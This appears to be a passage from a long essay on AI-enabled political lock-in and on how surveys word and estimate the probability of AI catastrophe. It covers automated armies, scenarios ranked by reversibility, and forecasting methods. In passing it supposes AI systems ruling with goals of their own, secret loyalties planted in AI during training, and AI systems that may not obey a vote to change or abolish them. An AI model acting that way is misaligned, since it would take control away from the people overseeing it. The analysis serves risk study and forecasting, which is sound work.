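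Automating the army and the police would remove both the officers who could plot against the regime and the soldiers who could refuse its orders. This is the strongest part of the case for lock-in, because most dictators have fallen in one of these ways. A government that only gave its human generals better software would gain much less protection.

A regime that relied on AI systems would face a new danger of sabotage. Whoever trained the systems, wrote their instructions or controlled their updates would have the power that palace guards once had. Instead of winning over a regiment, a plotter could build a secret loyalty into a system before the regime copied it everywhere. Thorough testing might catch this, but the ruler would have to trust the testers too. That risk would shrink once loyal AI systems did all the testing, so the regime would probably be most vulnerable during the transition.

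### Lock-in escape velocity

MacAskill goes further than Finnveden and colleagues and argues that events within our lifetimes are fairly likely to have extremely long-lasting effects. Instead of "lock-in", he prefers the term "persistent path-dependence" for effects that could easily not have happened, last for a large part of civilization's future, and predictably change how good that future is. He expects uncertainty about the value of the future, measured as variance, to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI.

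Some of his mechanisms don't require a police state. Most new minds will probably be AI systems, and their makers will choose what the systems want. A dictator could therefore rule subjects who sincerely approve of the dictatorship and don't need to be watched. Even without a dictator, one generation could build its moral opinions into every mind after it. People might also learn to edit their own beliefs, so that a zealot could choose never to doubt again.

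Another mechanism is defense-dominance, where holding territory is much easier than conquering it. Castles and trenches gave defenders a temporary advantage, but star systems might be permanently easy to defend. Whoever settled them first could then keep them indefinitely, even if no single power ruled them all.

A regime wouldn't need these technologies at the start. Suppose a new world government can make itself very likely to survive for 10 years. If it uses those years to secure another 20, and those 20 to secure another 40, its temporary hold on power can become permanent. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

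If a regime's first stage lasts 10 years, each later stage lasts twice as long as the one before, and the regime has a 95 percent chance of surviving each stage, it has a 70 percent chance of surviving seven stages, or 1,270 years. If every stage lasted only 10 years, its chance of surviving that long would be about 0.15 percent. With doubling stages, it would have a 42 percent chance of surviving 17 stages, or 1.3 million years. If the chance of failure also halved at each stage, the regime would have about a 90 percent chance of never falling.

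The argument therefore depends on whether each period in power leads to a longer one. Something like this happens among dictators for a while. In Sandberg's data, new rulers are at high risk of losing power. The risk falls as they get rid of competitors, then slowly rises again, partly because of aging. Svolik describes how a leader who gets away with several power grabs can become too strong for allies to stop, though he thinks this should be rare. The evidence on whole states is less favorable to MacAskill. Scheffer and colleagues found that a state's risk of ending rose over its first two centuries.

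MacAskill also gives reasons to think that rulers would try to make their regimes permanent. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 people, and the sect had disappeared by 1350. Anyone who values something has a reason to hold on to the power to protect it. Democrats and fascists alike might fear that leaving the future open would let the other side win later.

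### Objections to permanent lock-in

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that immortality doesn't guarantee stable values. Firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values change. Software can also last indefinitely, but it "rots" as the systems around it change. Hanson also doubts that one power would take over, because many immortal beings could just as well compete with each other.

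The point about organizations is weaker than it looks, because firms and nations consist of people who die, disagree and pursue their own interests. A fully automated institution would have none of these problems. The point about software is stronger, because engineers can restore an old program exactly but not the world it was written for. A copy of an AI judge from a thousand years ago would have to learn about everything that had happened since. Finnveden and colleagues propose to handle this with repeated testing and, as a last resort, stagnation.

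In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Karnofsky raises competition as a problem for his argument that this century may be the most important in history. He thinks technology could greatly reduce most sources of change, including death, natural events and rulers' limited control over what happens in their countries. But societies could still attack one another, and advances in science seem less likely to prevent that. He gives three reasons why competition might end anyway. The first country to develop advanced AI might gain the equivalent of centuries of progress and take control. The great powers might divide up the galaxy by treaty. Or settlements in space might be easier to defend than to attack.

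Even if competition continued, the result might be predictable. Karnofsky thinks the most aggressive and hardest-working beings could come to dominate the galaxy, an outcome that no ruler would have chosen but that would be hard to avoid. He also thinks the future could stay open, perhaps because people deliberately keep it that way. He calls lock-in a serious possibility but says he is far from confident about it.

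*Could a 'permanent global totalitarian state' ever be permanent?*, an EA Forum post by an evolutionary psychologist, argues that an AI regime with fixed values would be brittle, because the people it oppressed would keep evolving and would eventually find its weaknesses. A regime that adapted as fast as they did would itself change, so it wouldn't be permanent either. One reply is that multicellular organisms have kept their cells under control for hundreds of millions of years, even though those cells mutate. Human evolution is also very slow compared with how quickly an AI system could adjust.

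The dilemma also assumes that a regime can't change its methods without changing its goals. A chess program can learn new openings and still play to win. Finnveden and colleagues, in their discussion of drift, leave open whether AI systems can keep methods and goals apart this cleanly. So the objection is strongest against systems whose values are hard to separate from everything else they learn.

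Others expect the effects of our actions, short of extinction, to "wash out" over a long enough time, because history has always kept changing. MacAskill replies that a roulette wheel spins unpredictably until the ball settles into one slot. The analogy shows that constant change can end, but a wheel stops because of friction, and history may have nothing similar. His case therefore depends on the mechanisms he describes, which would remove death, rivals and new inventions as causes of change. He also holds that values start out flexible and later harden, which Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) calls contentious. The abolition of slavery is a good counterexample, since slavery had lasted for thousands of years.

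MacAskill also argues that people who worry about AI takeover can't consistently appeal to washing out. Civilization would probably continue after a takeover under different rulers, so anyone who thinks a takeover would make the distant future worse already accepts that who rules can have permanent effects. He thinks extinction is a less special case than it seems, because if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not build a civilization in the time Earth has left.

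Constant change could lead to lock-in. Karnofsky points out that a society that stays open can change course later, while one that locks itself in may never get another chance. If the chance of entering a permanent state were 1 percent per century, the chance of entering one within 10,000 years would be 63 percent. This reasoning fails if locked-in states also end. If they lasted 10,000 years on average and the chance of entering one were still 1 percent per century, the world would repeatedly enter and leave them, spending about half its time locked in over the long run.

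MacAskill would like humanity to spend a long time reflecting on its values before doing anything irreversible, which would require limits on competition between nations. Hanson's most practical objection is that any power strong enough to impose those limits could use them to entrench itself. MacAskill acknowledges a "lock-in paradox", in which people have to lock in some institutions to prevent worse lock-in. In a 2026 interview with Wiblin, he also warned against fixing today's best guesses forever, because they may contain errors nobody can see yet. Hanson's objection is a good reason to divide the power to enforce such limits and to give it an expiry date.

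### Which historical evidence still applies?

The lifespans of empires are the least useful evidence for how long a world regime would last, because neighbors conquered many empires and a world regime would have no neighbors. A forecast based on those lifespans overstates, by an unknown amount, the chance that a world regime would end in a given year.

Isolated societies are a closer comparison. Japan suppressed guns for a long time, and one society has lasted in Tonga for thousands of years. Both cases suggest that a lack of rivals helps a social order last, though Tonga's rulers and customs must have changed many times.

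Internal decay could still threaten a regime that had no foreign enemies. The Pueblo farmers seem to have lost their attachment to an old way of life before modest shocks ended it. The rising administrative costs that Tainter describes could burden a world government as they burdened Rome, unless AI made administration cheap. The political scientist Yuhua Wang, featured in the Fairbank Center's *How an Emperor Can Lose His Power*, found that China's longest-reigning emperors presided over weak states, while emperors of strong states had short reigns. An elite capable of running a strong state can also depose its ruler. AI could let a ruler run a strong state without such an elite.

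The historical record is a reasonable guide to a world regime as long as people still staff it. Such a regime would probably split, reform or decay at some point, though perhaps only after several centuries. If AI systems did all the work, almost none of the record would apply, but that would not be evidence that the regime would last. Forecasters would have to judge the likelihood of drift, shared faults and sabotage without past cases to count.

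### Which lock-ins would be hardest to reverse?

The table ranks some scenarios from easiest to hardest to reverse. The ranking is a judgment based on how many of the historical causes of instability would still operate and who could act on them.

| Scenario | What could still end it |
|---|---|
| Several powers let AI enforce a treaty with an expiry date | The powers can refuse to renew it |
| A dictatorship uses AI but depends on human soldiers and officials | Coups, uprisings, succession, foreign pressure |
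| One country automates its army and police | War, foreign example, sabotage, a ruler's change of mind |
| People everywhere come to depend on AI for decisions, but still hold the legal power to overrule it | Joint action by governments, while people still have the skills to manage without AI |
| A small human group rules the world with automated forces | Quarrels among the rulers, sabotage, a change of mind |
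| AI enforces a world constitution that nobody can amend | Drift in its values, shared faults, hacking |
| AI systems with goals of their own rule the world | The same failures, though people might not regain control afterward |
| One fixed set of values spreads across many star systems | Little except independent drift or powerful aliens |

The position of worldwide dependence on AI is the most debatable, because it would change over time. Early on, the dependence would be much easier to reverse than a world dictatorship, because governments could still order ministries and companies to work without AI. After a few generations, nobody might know how to run a hospital or an army without it, and the dependence could be harder to reverse than a dictatorship.

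A regime can also move down the table. A country that automates its army could win a war and become a world government, and its rulers could later hand their authority to an AI system to stop their heirs from changing anything. Each step would remove people who could have reversed the previous one.

The ranking does not measure how bad each scenario would be, since a constitution that permanently banned slavery would belong in the same row as one that permanently required it. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could be stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic votes. Such an institution would belong near the top of the table if its AI systems really obeyed a vote to change or abolish them. Voters could test this early by ordering a small change that conflicts with the systems' original instructions.

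## How should the probability of AI catastrophe be asked and estimated?

Published estimates of the chance that AI ends in disaster range from below 0.01 percent, from the computer scientist Yann LeCun, to 99.9 percent, from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which collects such figures, warns that "doom" can mean extinction, existential catastrophe or permanent disempowerment, depending on the speaker. Many of the estimates also give no date by which the disaster would happen. Some of the spread therefore comes from people answering different questions, as it does in surveys and forecasting tournaments.

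### What the main forecasts covered

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants included experts on various threats and superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting political and economic events. The tournament defined an AI catastrophe as AI causing the deaths of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people being left. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, the median superforecaster gave a 2.13 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 0.38 percent chance of extinction. The median AI expert gave 12 percent and 3 percent. The two groups debated for four months, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither materially changed the other's views.

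The Forecasting Research Institute kept the 10 percent threshold for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys experts repeatedly. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results of the wave that ran in May and June 2026. The median expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2 percent if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10 percent if AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work by that year.

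The panel's median estimate was 62 percent for the chance that AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. For the larger catastrophe by 2050, the estimates were 1 percent with slow progress and 5 percent with rapid progress. Lowering the threshold alone therefore made the estimate 12 to 62 times as large.

Some studies use "catastrophic" for events nearer the smaller threshold. *New paper*, a post about a survey of 272 experts, uses it for more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or "civilizational-scale intangible impacts". The world produces $100 billion of goods and services in about seven hours. The experts put the chance of such a catastrophe within five years above 10 percent for 18 of the 24 kinds of AI risk they considered.

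The best-known figure comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes. It covered "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", in three versions:

- The outcome results from future AI advances, with no date.
- It results from people's inability to control advanced AI systems, again with no date.
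- It results from future AI advances within the next 100 years.

Between 41 and 51 percent of respondents gave a chance above 10 percent, depending on the version. For the first version, the median was 5 percent and the mean 16.2 percent, because a minority gave very high answers. AI Impacts ran the survey and, according to its *FAQ*, assigned the versions at random, so differences between them shouldn't come from who answered. In the 2022 round, the median was 5 percent for the first version and 10 percent for the second. These medians are inconsistent as a group opinion, because the second version asked about losing control of AI, which is only one of the ways AI advances could lead to the outcome.

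People who repeat these numbers often drop half the wording. *The AI Risk Spectrum* cites the mean for the third version, 14.4 percent, as an "extinction risk", although respondents who expected permanent disempowerment and no deaths could have given the same answer.

Two later studies reused the first version. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard event and found a mean of 50.5 percent before the event began. The audience had chosen to attend, picked from ranges instead of typing a number, and saw an added remark about AI development continuing unimpeded, so it is unclear how much of the gap reflects beliefs about AI. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked AI models the same question word for word. These models learn from text that includes earlier surveys and the debate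 about them, so their answer is weak evidence of anything beyond what people have already written.

In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within the next century at 1 in 10. This is one author's judgment, and he says his figures could easily be three times too high or too low.

### How a change of question closed a gap

In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute followed up its tournament by recruiting 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. At the end, the concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent and the skeptics put it at 0.12 percent, a ratio of about 170 to 1.

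This study defined existential catastrophe as extinction or "unrecoverable collapse". A collapse counted as unrecoverable if, for at least a million years, either the population stayed below one million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year, less than 1 percent of its present size. Two billion subsistence farmers who each produced $600 worth of food a year would be above both limits, even if industry never returned. The institute had wanted a definition closer to Ord's but couldn't find a workable test for an unrecoverable dystopia.

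The participants also considered a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years. These were extinction caused by AI, a halving of the population, and average well-being below 4 on a 10-point scale. Here the concerned group gave 40 percent and the skeptics 30. They mostly disagreed about timing:

| Period | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
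| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Whole period, as the chance that at least one outcome happens | 40% | 30% |

The skeptics' median estimates for the three periods add up to about 40 percent, but their median estimate for the whole period is 30 percent. This can happen because the person in the middle on one question may not be in the middle on another. Adding or multiplying published medians can therefore give a result that no forecaster believes.

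To help separate severity from permanence, Rosenberg and colleagues' forecasts of another outcome are useful: that more than 60 percent of people would die within a five-year period before 2100. The median forecast was 32 percent in the concerned group and 1 percent among the skeptics. Dividing each group's existential forecast by these figures suggests that the concerned group expected about 60 percent of such disasters to be permanent, and the skeptics about 12 percent. The 170-fold gap between their existential forecasts therefore combines a 32-fold difference on severity with a roughly 5-fold difference on permanence. This is a rough estimate because it divides medians and ignores slower disasters, but some skeptics did say that they gave weight to futures in which AI wrecks civilization and humanity recovers. A question about existential catastrophe does not distinguish those futures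 from ones in which nothing goes wrong.

### Which scenarios each wording leaves out

The four invented scenarios from the discussion of definitions show what each wording of the question would miss. They are a four-month infrastructure failure, a global breakdown that kills half of humanity, a world dictatorship, and prosperity without control.

*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, uses another boundary. It looks a few thousand years ahead and counts extinction, a drastic fall in population over thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy in which people can no longer make meaningful choices. It doesn't count AI systems taking political control if people remain free in their personal lives.

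| What counts | Infrastructure failure | Global breakdown | World dictatorship | Prosperity without control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage (LEAP) | Yes | Yes | Almost certainly | Not necessarily |
| Over 10% of people die within five years (tournament, LEAP) | No | Yes | Only if the regime kills on that scale | No |
| Fewer than 5,000 people left (tournament) | No | No | No | No |
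| Extinction or similar disempowerment (AI researchers) | No | Unclear | Unclear, since some humans hold power | Yes, if permanent |
| Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI (Ord) | No | If the AI is unaligned and survivors never rebuild | No, if the AI obeys its rulers | Yes, if permanent and the AI is unaligned |
| Extinction or a million-year collapse (Rosenberg and colleagues) | No | Only if the population or economy stays tiny | No | No |
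| Extinction, halved population or low well-being (Rosenberg and colleagues) | No | Yes | If well-being falls far enough | No |
| Extinction, near-extinction or lost autonomy (Cappelen and colleagues) | No | Only if the population stays drastically reduced | Probably not, since humans rule | Not if people stay free in private life |

Almost every wording either omits world dictatorship or is vague about it. The LEAP panel comes closest with a question about national governments. The median expert gives about a 25 percent chance that, if AI progresses rapidly, at least two of the eight democracies among the ten largest economies will have become authoritarian by 2040. This forecast covers whether individual countries become authoritarian, but not how long those regimes would last. None of these figures gives the probability of an AI-backed world regime.

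The panel's 10 percent and the researchers' 5 percent are probabilities of different outcomes, though the numbers look close. The panel's estimate includes a pandemic that AI helped create and from which the world recovered in a century. The researchers' estimate excludes such a pandemic and may include a loss of control that kills nobody and leaves people comfortable.

### Which forecasts could anyone check?

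Questions about deaths are the easiest to settle. If there are still statisticians in 2100, they can work out whether a tenth of humanity died in some five-year period. They may disagree about whether AI was the cause, which is hard to establish when a war or an epidemic involves many decisions by both people and machines.

Nobody would be left to record a "yes" to a question about human extinction. A "yes" to a question about permanent collapse could not be confirmed either, because however long we waited, recovery might still come later. The million-year definition makes permanence precise, but confirming a "yes" under it would take a million years, about 200 times as long as writing has existed. The AI researchers' question does not define "permanent", so respondents had to supply their own definitions.

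Forecasting tournaments normally reward people for being right, which is impossible when nobody will see the outcome. For its long-run questions, the 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring, which rewarded participants for accurately predicting what other groups of forecasters would say. Hadshar reports some evidence that people who do this well also make good short-range forecasts, but it is unclear whether this holds for distant events. The method encourages careful thought about other people's arguments, but it can't correct an error that everyone shares.

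Forecasts of how a panel will judge an outcome are easy to misreport as probabilities of the outcome itself. A LEAP report presented forecasters' predictions of how panelists would judge the state of AI in 2030 as probabilities of each state. *Introducing LEAP* records that the institute restored the original meaning after readers objected. The average expert expected 23 percent of panelists to say that AI most closely resembled the rapid-progress scenario. A person could be certain of rapid progress and still expect only 23 percent of the panel to agree.

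Splitting a forecast into steps helps readers see where it comes from, but doesn't make it easier to check. Cappelen and colleagues list four ways humanity could survive powerful AI: scientists never manage to build it, governments ban it, its goals are compatible with human survival, or people reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If each has a 90 percent chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have failed, the risk is 0.1 to the fourth power, or 1 in 10,000. If each has a 10 percent chance, the risk is 66 percent. A ninefold difference in the chance of failure at each step becomes a 6,561-fold difference in the answer, and nobody can score forecasts of these steps over a few thousand years.

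Sienicki and Sienicki decline to give a numerical probability of extinction. That avoids false precision, but anyone deciding how much to spend on prevention still relies on some probability, even if unstated.

### Replacing "unrecoverable" with movement between states

*Two tools for rethinking existential risk* belongs to a series of essays that would avoid part of the problem by dropping the word "unrecoverable". The essay argues that labeling an event existential or not treats a question of degree as a yes-or-no one. A disaster short of extinction changes the odds of a good long-run future by some amount, and forecasters should estimate that amount.

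The series describes civilization as being in one of seven states: extinction, a scramble for survival, a pre-industrial world, an industrial one, a "time of perils" in which people can build technology capable of wrecking civilization, settlement of several planets, and settlement of several star systems, which represents lasting safety. The forecaster estimates the chance of moving from each state to every other. A collapse is a move backward, after which civilization may recover and perhaps collapse again. Such a model is a Markov chain when the chance of the next move depends only on the current state.

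Suppose today's civilization has a 70 percent chance of reaching lasting safety, a 25 percent chance of collapsing first and a 5 percent chance of dying out. After nine collapses in ten, people rebuild. If *S* is the chance of eventually reaching safety, and a rebuilt civilization faces the same odds as ours, then

S = 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.9 × S

which gives *S* = 90 percent. Right after a collapse, the chance is 0.9 × 90, or 81 percent. Now suppose that rebuilt civilizations have less coal and metal to work with, and only a 50 percent chance of reaching safety against a 45 percent chance of collapsing again. The chance of eventual safety is then 89 percent today and 76 percent after a collapse. People rebuild equally often in both versions, yet a collapse costs 9 points in the first and 13 in the second. A forecast that stopped at "90 percent recover" would miss the difference.

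The method also separates the end of a bad state from recovery. If a world regime has a 10 percent chance of ending each century, and a third of such endings are wars that wreck civilization, then after a thousand years 35 percent of such regimes would still be in power and another 22 percent would have ended in a breakdown. Counting only the surviving regimes would imply that 65 percent of the worlds had been freed, when the true share is 43 percent.

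The model's weakness is the number of inputs it needs. *Fruit picking as an existential risk* describes the series' model as too simple to compare the damage from AI with the damage from other catastrophes, though probably already too complicated for practical use. A proper comparison would need inputs such as the yearly risk of disasters of various sizes, the difficulty of recovering from each, the difficulty of flourishing afterward, and the effect of preventing one kind on the others. History provides measurements for very few of these. According to the paper, the model also handles AI and long-lasting totalitarian governments poorly, and those are the cases that matter most here.

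*Existential Risk Modelling with Continuous-Time Markov Chains* uses a chain in which each move between states has a yearly rate, so history doesn't have to be divided into equal steps. In a standard Markov chain, whether discrete or continuous in time, the chance of each move doesn't depend on how long the current state has lasted. This is a serious flaw for modelling breakdowns and regimes, whose prospects may change with age. Splitting states by age, for example into a breakdown's first 50 years and everything after, partly fixes it.

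The choice of states also involves a value judgment. If settling the stars is the only success, people who live happily on Earth until the sun makes it uninhabitable count as having failed. A forecaster can reject that judgment and keep the method. For AI, a more useful set of states might be a civilization that people govern, a global breakdown, a world regime that uses AI, rule by AI systems, and extinction.

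### A worked forecast over 1,000 years

A small version of this approach uses three events. Suppose a forecaster gives the following illustrative chances that AI causes each one before 2100, and assumes that at most one happens.

- Extinction: 1 percent.
- Global breakdown: 4 percent.
- A world regime backed by AI: 3 percent.

Counting every event gives 8 percent. Counting only what is still unrecovered 1,000 years after the event requires two more inputs, the share of breakdowns that persist (*b*) and the share of regimes that persist (*r*):

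P(unrecovered) = 1% + 4% × b + 3% × r

An optimist might set *b* at 5 percent, the share that would never recover from an ordinary disaster that ended, and *r* at 3 percent, the chance that a typical state lasts 1,000 years. The total is 1 + 0.2 + 0.09, or about 1.3 percent. A pessimist might set *b* at 33 percent, because a hostile AI could outlast the collapse it caused, and *r* at 80 percent, because AI could remove most of what has brought regimes down. The total is 1 + 1.32 + 2.4, or about 4.7 percent.

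The optimist and the pessimist agree completely about what AI will do this century. Their totals differ by a factor of 3.7 because of what they believe about the centuries afterward. Changing one input at a time shows which belief matters more:

| Breakdowns that persist | Regimes that persist | Unrecovered after 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 1.3% |
| 33% | 3% | 2.4% |
| 5% | 80% | 3.6% |
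| 33% | 80% | 4.7% |

Varying the persistence of regimes changes the unrecovered total by 2.3 points, twice as much as varying the persistence of breakdowns, even though a regime is less likely than a breakdown. The persistence of regimes also determines how useful other research is. If regimes last as long as typical states, learning that a regime is twice as likely as the forecaster thought adds only 0.09 points to the total. If 80 percent of regimes persist, the same finding adds 2.4 points. Doubling the probability of extinction adds 1 point in every row.

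A horizon of 10,000 years gives different answers, and whether they are higher or lower depends on why regimes last. Two forecasters could both give AI-backed regimes an 80 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years, but for different reasons. One might think that every such regime has the same low hazard rate, about 0.022 percent a year, roughly a fifteenth of a typical state's. The other might think that four regimes in five can never fall, while the fifth is as fragile as past states. The table shows how many percentage points regimes add to the total in each case.

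| Years after the takeover | Regimes as fragile as typical states | All regimes have the same low hazard | Four in five never fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0.3 | 2.4 |
| 1 million | 0 | 0 | 2.4 |

If the share of persistent breakdowns stays the same, the pessimist's total at 10,000 years is 2.6 percent on the second view and 4.7 percent on the third. A single forecast for 1,000 years can't distinguish the two views. A forecast for a century is even less informative, since a regime as fragile as the typical state would have a 71 percent chance of lasting that long. Asking forecasters for the probability of the same outcome at several horizons shows whether they expect a slow decline or a real lock-in.

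The optimist's 5 percent was the share of collapses from which people never rebuild. Using it at 1,000 years assumes that rebuilding after all other collapses is complete by then, but Rodriguez's and Jehn's estimates allow for it to take several thousand years. If a breakdown reduces people to hunting and gathering and Jehn's 5,000 years is right, people will not have recovered from any breakdown by 1,000 years, and the optimist's total rises from 1.3 to 5.1 percent. By 10,000 years it would fall back to about 1.2 percent. These totals would probably be different if recovery meant only a return to today's population.

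A longer horizon therefore tends to lower the total when the events must begin before a fixed date, because people have more time to recover. It tends to raise the total when new events can begin throughout the period. An 8 percent chance per century, for example, becomes a 57 percent chance of at least one event in ten centuries. This is why the skeptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' study look much more worried over a thousand years than before 2100. A question that uses one date both for when events must begin and for when recovery is judged can lead respondents to mix up the two effects.

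A forecast should report the 8 percent alongside the 1.3 percent and the 4.7 percent, with the persistence shares that connect them. The unrecovered total would leave out a breakdown that killed four billion people but from which humanity recovered in 900 years, as well as a tyranny that lasted 30 generations. Someone planning food reserves needs the 8 percent, while someone worried about the whole future of humanity needs the unrecovered total.

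### How to write a better question

A good question specifies the variable that has to change. "Collapse" and "disempowerment" are poor choices because each combines several variables. Once forecasters know they are predicting, say, world population or the ability of elected governments to overrule AI systems, an answer of 5 percent has a definite meaning.

The threshold should be defined just as carefully. About 60 million people die every year, so close to 4 percent of everyone alive today will die within five years without any catastrophe. A question about the deaths of 10 percent should specify whether ordinary deaths count. One of LEAP's forecasts shows how much such details matter. Its experts gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed,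 the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count, because Anthropic had already released the models.

The dates in the question have to cover both when the event may begin and how long it must persist. The date of the forecast matters too. Participants in the 2022 tournament stopped updating on October 31 of that year, a month before ChatGPT appeared, so their forecasts reflect what informed people thought then.

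Forecasters should also state their reference class. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the skeptics were somewhat anchored on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the arrival of more intelligent species, such as humans, which has often wiped out less intelligent ones, such as large mammals on most continents. Two people with these starting points can debate for eight weeks without changing their estimates, but stating their reference classes would at least help them see why they disagree. A forecast of recovery might use populations that lost a large share of their members, but those cases are of little use for forecasting what happens to regimes. A survey should therefore collect a separate reference class for each part of the forecast.

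The format of the answer can affect an estimate as much as the subject does. A reader of Hadshar's summary notes that in a survey of the public linked to the tournament, the median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5 percent to 1 in 15 million when the researchers changed the wording and the examples. The reader also notes that the tournament's background material listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were 5 percent. Researchers can't remove such influences entirely, but they can test two formats on random halves of a group and publish what the forecasters read beforehand.

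Above all, questions should elicit severity and recovery separately, from the same people, with each person's answers multiplied together before anyone takes a median. Short horizons belong in the set because someone can check them. If a breakdown happened, survivors could see within 50 years whether recovery was going as forecasters had expected. A set that replaced the AI researchers' single question might look like this:

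1. What is the chance that, in some five-year period beginning before 2100, at least half of the people alive at its start die, with the actions or failures of AI systems, or people's use of them, as a main cause? Ordinary deaths count toward the half.
2. If that happens, what is the chance that world population is back to its level at the start of the period within 50, 200 and 1,000 years? What is the chance that at least half of adults can read at each of those dates?
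3. What is the chance that, before 2100, one government or ruling group controls the armed forces of every country and relies on AI systems for most of its policing?
4. If that happens, what is the chance that the same group, its chosen successors or its AI systems still hold that control 10, 100 and 1,000 years later?
5. What is the chance that, before 2100, no parliament, court or government in any major power can reverse a decision that AI systems have made about its armed forces or its budget? If that happens, what is the chance that at least one of them regains this power within 10, 100 and 1,000 years?
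6. Which past cases did you start from for each answer, and how far did you move from their base rate?
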